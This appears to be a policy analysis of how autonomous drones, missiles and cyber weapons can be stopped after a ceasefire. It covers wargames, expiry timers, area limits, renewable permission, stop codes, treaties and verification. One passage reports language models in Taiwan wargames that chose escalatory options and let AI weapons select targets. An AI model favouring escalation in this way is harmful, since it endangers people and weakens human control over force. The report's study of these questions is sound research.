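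Players who did not know how Purple used AI also considered moving ships and aircraft away from Purple to show restraint. They could rely on Green's forces to obey. Purple's actions were scripted regardless of what Green did, so the exercise could not show whether the withdrawal would have worked, or how Purple would have reacted if one of Green's drones had attacked while the rest of the force withdrew.

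### Whether machines can recognise restraint

RAND warned that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signs that an opponent wants to de-escalate. It listed this among the implications for deterrence, separately from its lessons from the wargame. The prediction is plausible because a pause in firing can mean that an enemy is giving way, reloading or preparing a trap, and people use a lot of context to tell these apart.

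Players in the CSIS exercises wanted to send more surveillance aircraft to watch Purple, but similarly feared that its automated warning systems would mistake the flights for preparation for an attack. Others replied that software trained on past events would treat war as unlikely, because states often send surveillance aircraft and seldom go to war. This would be reassuring in an ordinary crisis but might be a weakness when a real attack was coming.

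Later games tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as decision-makers. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play both moves of their Taiwan game in place of the expert teams. GPT-4 chose 10 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, and GPT-4o chose 9 about as often. In the first move, all three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick out targets. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices.

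Schneider, who also worked on that study, told reporters that it was almost as if AI understood "escalation, but not de-escalation", according to Futurism. In another Taiwan game, however, an AI was more cautious than a human team. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compares how the two played the role of America's National Security Council. The human team decided not to use force to defend two small islands, Kinmen and Matsu, but sent escorts to help ships run China's blockade and warned that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down against the human team but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI.

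A single comparison like this could easily have gone the other way. But it shows that caution can fail too, so an AI's effect on a crisis does not depend only on how aggressive it is. The models in all these tests are old, and newer ones may behave quite differently. War on the Rocks (2026) adds that games played entirely by language models show how the models behave but provide little evidence about a conflict that people control.

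Once a weapon has lost its communications link, what it can sense may matter more than how well it judges. The human teams and chatbots in these games received written briefings on what the enemy had done, but a drone lying on the seabed would not. Its most common sign of enemy restraint might be a lack of targets, which could equally mean that it was waiting in the wrong place.

### A game about stopping

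No account of these games describes players ordering a halt that their weapons could not receive. Most of the games could not have raised the problem. RAND's game ended with American players considering another attack, Aquatic Tiger ended with the war growing, and CSIS's game was scripted so that the rival could not stop. The CNAS exercise was about keeping a crisis from becoming a war. Other studies of autonomous forces have addressed different questions. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) tested how well remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles would perform in small land battles.

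The games support some of the concerns about recall. Players misread machines, blamed a rival for an attack nobody had claimed, and escalated from destroying uncrewed systems to killing people. The games have not yet tested whether players would abandon a ceasefire they wanted because of an attack that came after it began.

A suitable game would begin near the end of a war. Two teams fight for a couple of turns, and each sends out twenty submarine drones. The umpires then offer a ceasefire on terms that both teams have reason to accept. One team orders its drones to stop, and twelve confirm the order, but eight do not reply. The team has to decide whether to warn the other side and how much to reveal about where the eight might be.

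On the fourth day of the ceasefire, an explosion sinks one team's supply ship. The umpires tell both teams about the sinking but not who caused it. The team that lost the ship chooses whether to ask for an explanation, retaliate or do nothing. If accused, the other team has to answer without knowing whether the weapon was its own. The game then continues for a simulated month, so a team that lets one attack pass may face another.

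The researchers would make this an experiment by changing only what the victims knew before the same sinking. Some would learn that their enemy could recall all its drones, and others that it had lost contact with several. Unreachable weapons will usually also make more attacks, but if the number of attacks varied too, the researchers couldn't tell whether a ceasefire failed because of that number or because of what people believed about the attacks.

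Victims who know that some drones are out of contact may be more willing to accept that the sinking was an accident. But they also have reason to expect more sinkings, and may decide that a ceasefire with such an enemy is not worth keeping.

Some accused teams would also need a secret option to attack on purpose and blame a lost drone. If no team cheated, players would soon guess that every attack was an accident, and the researchers would learn little from their patience about a real ceasefire. The researchers could compare how often victims forgave cheating teams with how often they punished honest ones, and check whether an early warning helped victims tell the two apart.

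Such an experiment would need many players. If the ceasefire survived in 70% of games in one version and 40% in the other, researchers would need about 42 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a gap. With two teams of four or five people in each game, they would need about 750 players, more than three times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. A script could replace the accused team and halve the number, but then researchers would not learn how governments behave when they do not know what their own weapons have done.

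A cheaper first step would be to add one turn to existing wargames. When Aquatic Tiger ended, for example, American drones were still fighting in the Luzon Strait. The umpires could have announced a ceasefire for the next morning and asked the American team which of its drones it could contact.

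## Designs and rules that make weapons stop

A navy that cannot contact its drones depends on the limits engineers built into them before launch. Engineers can add a timer that disables the weapon, restrict where it may attack, or program it to stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. All of these limits make the weapon less useful in a war, so a government has to decide how much fighting power to give up for a ceasefire that may be months away.

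### Expiry timers

An expiry timer stops a weapon a set time after launch without needing a message, so it works even if communications are jammed or an air strike has destroyed the headquarters that launched the weapon.

A 1996 protocol on landmines, part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), distinguishes three ways a weapon can stop working. Self-destruction blows it up, self-neutralisation uses a mechanism to make it inoperable, and self-deactivation occurs when an essential part, such as the battery, runs out for good. A sea mine that stops by either of the last two methods leaves explosives on the seabed and looks the same as a live one, which was the US Navy's problem at Haiphong. Self-destruction leaves less doubt, but an explosion during a ceasefire could look like an attack unless the owner has announced it.

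Timers also fail. The 1996 protocol allows up to 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. It also requires a backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If a government sent out 200 autonomous weapons that only just met the 30-day standard, 20 could still be live after that deadline.

A weapon with a short timer spends much of its life in transit. Suppose a submarine drone needs four days to reach its patrol area. With a 30-day timer it spends 26 days there, and with a ten-day timer only six, so the navy needs more than four launches with the shorter timer to match the coverage of one with the longer timer. But in the earlier example of twenty drones out of contact, ten-day timers would cut the expected number of late attacks from 5.2 to at most 1.9.

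An enemy that knows the timer's length can also keep its ships in port until the timer runs out. The owner can respond by sending replacements, as the Americans did off North Vietnam, or by giving each drone a different, randomly chosen expiry date. If the dates range from 5 to 15 days after launch, the enemy has to wait 15 days to be safe, and after a ceasefire everyone else has to wait that long too.

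### Area limits

An area limit confines attacks to a region stored in the weapon's memory. The weapon can still attack after a ceasefire, but its owner knows where attacks could happen and can warn ships to stay away. An area limit also suits a local ceasefire, if commanders know before launch which area the ceasefire will cover.

An area limit depends on accurate navigation. Militaries often jam satellite navigation, and its signals do not reach submerged craft. A submarine drone therefore has to estimate its position from its own movements, and its error grows over time. A careful designer would shrink the permitted area as the error grows. If a drone patrols a square 20 nautical miles on each side and its position could be off by 3 miles, it should attack only when its estimated position is in the inner square, 14 miles on each side, which is about half the area. Once the possible error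 reaches 10 miles, it should not attack at all. An area limit with this margin therefore also sets a time limit, which the drone can extend only by surfacing to check its position.

### Scheduled contact and renewable permission

Under scheduled contact, a weapon checks for orders at set times. In the earlier model, one check a day prevented most late attacks by submarine drones. Each check exposes a mast that the enemy may detect, and regular checks are easier to detect. A designer could instead have the drone check just before it attacks, when a stop order matters most. But it would then probably be near enemy sensors, and the target may leave while the drone waits for a message.

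The designer still has to decide what the weapon should do if no signal arrives. Under renewable permission, the weapon stops attacking unless it keeps receiving fresh authorisation, so leaders who want a ceasefire can stop sending authorisation.

The Cold War bombers that turned back unless they received an attack order used a simpler version of this. In a 1958 memorandum to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the US Air Force chief of staff described a concept called "Fail Safe". He worried that the bombers could not take off soon enough to escape a Soviet attack. Under the plan, no crew would fly past an agreed point on its route without a "go" word. The point varied with every mission, and crews had to check the order before they continued, according to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*. President Eisenhower approved the system that year under the name "Positive Control", the National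 Security Archive reports.

In tests, 95% of the aircraft received the "go" word, and the Air Force expected nearly 100% with better equipment. At 95%, about five in every hundred bombers would have turned back in a real war, and more if the Soviet Union had jammed the signal. The Air Force accepted this loss because requiring the word let it launch the bombers before anyone had decided to attack.

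The ability to turn back also made the bombers easier to launch. The chief of staff had already ordered Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, to launch its alert aircraft automatically in a defence emergency. He wrote that it could do this without "the slightest risk" if the warning proved false. But the Soviet Union might have seen the bombers coming without knowing their instructions. A government that trusts its recall system may likewise launch autonomous weapons earlier and more often, which gives the system more chances to fail.

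The bombers needed permission only once, whereas an autonomous weapon under renewable permission needs it repeatedly. Suppose headquarters sends a renewal message every hour during a ten-hour mission, and each message has a 90% chance of getting through. The designer chooses how many messages in a row the weapon can miss before it stops.

| Missed messages that stop the weapon | Chance that it is still active after ten hours | Longest it can attack after its last message |
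|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 1 hour |
| 2 in a row | 92% | 2 hours |
| 3 in a row | 99% | 3 hours |

Tolerating a few missed messages helps a great deal when messages fail independently. But jamming makes them fail together, so an enemy that could jam every message for three hours would stop all the weapons in the area, even under the most tolerant rule.

### The jamming dilemma

A weapon that receives no signal cannot detect whether the cause is jamming, a broken antenna or a decision at headquarters not to transmit. Any rule the designer chooses for that situation has a drawback.

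| Rule when no message arrives | During the war | After a ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Jamming disarms the weapon | The weapon stops even if no order reaches it |
| Continue | Jamming has no effect | Jamming can prevent recall |
| Continue until a timer expires | Jamming has no effect, but the enemy can wait | Attacks can continue until the timer expires |

Militaries will probably prefer weapons that keep operating after they lose contact. An enemy at war has good reason to jam a weapon that stops when it loses contact, so its owner can expect jamming to disable it in the first days of fighting. Any harm from a weapon that keeps operating comes later and may fall on a different government.

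Once the enemy wants a ceasefire, it benefits if the recall succeeds, because its own ships and bases are the targets. The two sides could therefore agree not to jam one frequency for the first few hours of the ceasefire and broadcast their stop orders on it, while still jamming all the others. Each side could detect whether the other was keeping the agreement. This would not stop a weapon that has no working receiver, and someone who wanted the war to continue could still jam the frequency.

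Designers can reduce how much a weapon's owner loses when the weapon stops. A drone that has lost contact could hold its fire, stay where it is and resume if a valid message arrives, so that jamming only pauses it. Designers could also let it attack without contact for the first three days and require permission after that. An enemy that discovers the rule can wait three days before it starts jamming, but by then the owner may have sunk the ships it most wanted to sink.

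### Stop codes

A weapon with a broadcast stop code keeps operating until it receives one particular signal, so headquarters does not have to keep renewing permission. The signal has to be hard to forge.

The simplest protection is a one-time code. Before launch, headquarters picks a random number, such as 48213907, and stores one copy in the weapon and another in a safe. Because the number is random and nobody has transmitted it, an enemy cannot work it out from earlier messages. Each guess at an eight-digit code has a one in 100 million chance of being correct.

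Once headquarters has broadcast the code, anyone listening knows it and can use it to stop other weapons that respond to the same code. This matters if the ceasefire is local or soon collapses. Giving each group of weapons its own code avoids the problem, but headquarters then has more codes to protect and more messages to send.

If a weapon locked after a few wrong codes, as a bank card does, an enemy could send wrong codes on purpose to lock out the real one. Using a longer code is a safer way to prevent guessing. At 200 bits per second, a typical speed for the radio that reaches submarines, an enemy could try about 16 million 32-bit codes in 30 days, with a 0.4% chance of finding the right one. A 64-bit code takes only a sixth of a second longer to send and reduces the chance to about one in two trillion.

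### Destroying nuclear missiles after launch

During the Cold War, the United States fitted its test missiles with explosives so that someone on the ground could destroy one that flew off course. Strategic Air Command refused to put them on missiles meant for war. Its commander, General Thomas Power, thought that people with inside knowledge could use them to "dud" the weapons, and the command feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up the missiles in flight. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes this account from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*.

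In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that engineers could overcome this fear. Frankel noted that Washington and Moscow had promised in 1971 to make every effort to disarm or destroy a nuclear weapon involved in an accident or an unauthorised launch. But the United States had deployed no means of doing this once a missile was in the air, and Frankel found no official study of the question.

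In Frankel's design, sensors detect a launch and alert a control centre. If the launch was unauthorised, the centre sends a 32-bit code to the missile through a satellite. The transmitter would need only about 12 watts to send fifty different codes six times each within ten minutes. The missile would accept only a limited number of attempts. With 100 guesses, an enemy would have about one chance in 43 million of finding the code.

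Theft of the code was a more serious danger. Operators would have to change the code regularly in case a spy had copied it, and each new code would have to be sent between the missile and the control centre. Frankel suggested encrypting each new code with a one-time pad, a random key that both ends already hold. The sender compares the code with the key and writes 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ.

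| | Digits |
|---|---|
| New stop code | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Shared key | 1 1 0 1 1 0 |
| What the sender transmits | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

The control centre compares the transmitted digits with its own copy of the key and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper who intercepts 010011 learns nothing, because without the key every six-digit code is equally likely. The sender must use each key only once.

Frankel proposed guarding against spies by splitting each code among several sites, so that rebuilding it would require a certain number of parts. Splitting also helps keep a code available after an attack on headquarters. In the invented example below, each site independently has a 60% chance of surviving the war and a 5% chance of leaking what it holds.

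| Where the code is | Chance that the owner can still send it | Chance that the enemy can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| All at one site | 60% | 5% |
| Five sites, any three needed | 68% | 0.1% |
| Five sites, any two needed | 91% | 2.3% |

Frankel's last safeguard was a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. Leaders could send it once they had made an irreversible decision to attack, and a stolen stop code would then be useless. This works for the accidents and unauthorised launches that Frankel had in mind, but not for a ceasefire, when the weapons that need recalling are mostly ones that leaders sent out deliberately. A government that had used the second code could no longer stop them.

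The target country would also need proof that the missile was no longer a threat. Disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but Frankel thought it would not be enough by itself, because the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate. A ballistic missile's warhead could explode far above the earth, where the target country's instruments would detect the blast. A cruise missile could disarm its warhead, turn towards an empty stretch of ocean, climb to become easier to see and broadcast its change of course. An armed drone with enough fuel could do the same when a ceasefire begins, and the other side could watch it leave.

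By 2024 the United States still had no way to recall a nuclear missile. Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and the head of a technology company, argue that modern encryption makes a one-way abort link safe and that the Pentagon should include one in Sentinel, its next land-based missile. They would let the president use it after a reconciliation as well as after an accident, which is closer to a true recall. But Power also worried about insiders, and encryption does little to stop someone who already has the code. Allen and Levin admit that their plan depends on electronics that nobody has tampered with.

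Reliability is another objection. Retired submarine commanders were extremely uncomfortable with Frankel's idea, mainly because extra parts could make the weapons less dependable.

Both objections are weaker for conventional drones. An enemy with the stop codes for a country's nuclear missiles might be able to attack without fear of retaliation, but one that stole the codes for forty loitering munitions could disable only those forty. A military can reasonably refuse to put stop codes on its nuclear missiles and still put them on its drones.

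### Cyber weapons

Malicious software can also keep attacking after leaders want it to stop. In *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict*, Axelrod (2022) recommends that governments design cyber weapons that can be turned off and keep them under the control of national leaders. The victim of a cyberattack may not know who is responsible, and outsiders cannot see a cyber force stand down as they can see an army leave a border. An attack that continues after a halt would therefore be hard to explain. Axelrod also wants states to declare publicly that they build and plan to use their cyber weapons this way.

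Some malware has had similar features. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world in May 2017, shut down if it received a reply from a certain web address. Nobody owned the address, and a British researcher who found it in the code halted most of the outbreak by registering it. WannaCry's creators may not have meant it as an off switch, but the case shows that anyone who finds an unprotected stop signal can use it.

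Malware in a network with no internet connection is much like a drone that has lost its control link. Stuxnet was designed to work inside such networks, where an expiry date is one of the few controls that still work. Axelrod adds that a government must be able to stop its allies, proxies and patriotic hackers, who may have their own weapons.

### The limits of 1907

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 limits how long some weapons can stay dangerous after their users lose control of them. It bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also bans anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose and torpedoes that stay live after missing their target (text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian).

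| Weapon | When it must become harmless |
|---|---|
| Drifting contact mine | Within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it |
| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its target |

The rule for drifting mines amounts to requiring a timer that starts when contact is lost and disables the mine when it runs out. Mines that stay anchored have no fixed time limit, but governments must do their utmost to make them harmless "within a limited time", announce the danger zones once military needs allow, and remove the mines after the war.

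A submarine drone out of contact is more like a drifting mine than an anchored one, because nobody can mark its position on a chart. A one-hour limit would let a drone moving at three knots travel three nautical miles after its last contact. Navies want such drones for missions that last weeks, so they would probably reject or ignore the limit.

The convention applies only if every country in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* concludes that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 and effectively excludes modern influence mines. It finds, however, that the convention shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to accept through practice. A drone that homes in on ships does not fit the definition of a contact mine either, so the one-hour limit is useful mainly as a precedent.

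### Rules between rivals

In 2024 CNAS proposed confidence-building measures for American and Chinese uncrewed craft. Such measures are arrangements to share information or follow rules that make incidents less likely to cause war. The proposal includes a way to show that an operator has lost control of a craft, zones that armed craft would stay out of, and radio frequencies for crewed ships and aircraft to communicate with uncrewed ones. Each side would also avoid interfering with the other's navigation sensors and control links, so that fewer drones would lose contact with their operators during a crisis.

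Civilian ships and aircraft already have signals for loss of control. A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and in the United States an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its link can transmit transponder code 7400. If an armed drone did something similar, people nearby would know that nobody was steering it and could move away or shoot it down. But the signal would reveal the drone's position, so a navy would switch it off on any mission that relied on hiding. A government could also turn it on to make a deliberate attack look like a loss of control.

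Under the CNAS proposal, either country could exempt its craft from the rules at any time, except from a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. This makes the rules easier to accept but also easier to abandon. CNAS points to the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea, which reduced the number and severity of collisions, although Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s. India and China had agreements to limit weapons along their border, and when their troops clashed in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. Soldiers still died, but the agreements may have kept the number of deaths down.

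### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the CCW, where a group of government experts spent three years on a draft known as the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes several of the designs described above. Under this draft, states should ensure either that people can deactivate a lethal autonomous weapon "in a timely manner" or that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. They should also limit where and how long it operates, which types of target it can attack and how many attacks it can make on its own, and confine it to a defined perimeter.

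The draft gives no figures. Because it accepts either deactivation or a built-in mechanism, a weapon that nobody can contact could comply. Under the definition in the CCW's landmine protocol, a drone whose battery runs out for good has deactivated itself, so a submarine drone that roams for a month might satisfy this clause. These measures are meant to ensure compliance with humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war, and none of them refers to ceasefires. The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop or request input from an operator.

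The December wording was provisional. The UN's disarmament office lists another version from June 2026 and a final report, which the group adopted by consensus on 4 September (UNODA, 2026). The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to other diplomats the following week. He said that it specifies how people should exercise control, but he did not mention deactivation or time limits (United Nations, transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had demanded major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia's delegate said each state should choose its own methods of control. The final clauses may therefore be weaker than December's.

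On 21 November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend two more years developing rules. They will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a rule.

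The same convention's landmine protocol contains exact figures, and negotiators could set a similar limit for autonomous weapons, such as a maximum number of hours that a weapon may keep attacking after its last contact. They would probably need different limits for the air and the sea, because a ten-hour limit would affect few loitering munitions but almost every submarine drone. The countries that build long-range drones would have the most to lose, and they can veto any such limit.

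### What outsiders can check

Even countries that accept a limit may doubt that their rivals are obeying it. CNAS recommends basing rules on what outsiders can observe, such as a craft's position, movements, markings and broadcasts. It thinks outsiders could not readily check how the craft will respond in an emergency.

Timers, area limits and stop codes are also hard to check, because they are mostly software. An inspector who read the software in one drone could not be sure that the others ran the same version, and the owner could change the software overnight. A demonstration proves only that a drone can stop when its owner wants it to. Different views of verification make inspections harder to arrange. According to CNAS, China tends to see trust as a condition for verification, whereas Western governments more often use verification to build trust.

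Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. Inspectors who measure a drone's battery and the power it needs can work out the longest time it could operate, which no software update can extend. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals could build drones with small batteries or fuel tanks, but they would have a shorter range in a war. Inspectors would still have to worry about drones they had not seen.

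A government can benefit from drones designed to stop even without proving to its rivals that they will, because a drone that stops on time cannot restart a war the government wants to end. Proof matters more when a rival has to decide whether to send its ships back to sea. Seeing the drones comply is then more useful to the rival than access to their software. A ceasefire agreement could require drones to surface, as the Allies required of German submarines in May 1945, and to transmit their positions until someone collects them. Any drone that failed to surface would still be dangerous, but both sides would know how many were missing if they had made a count before the drones left port.
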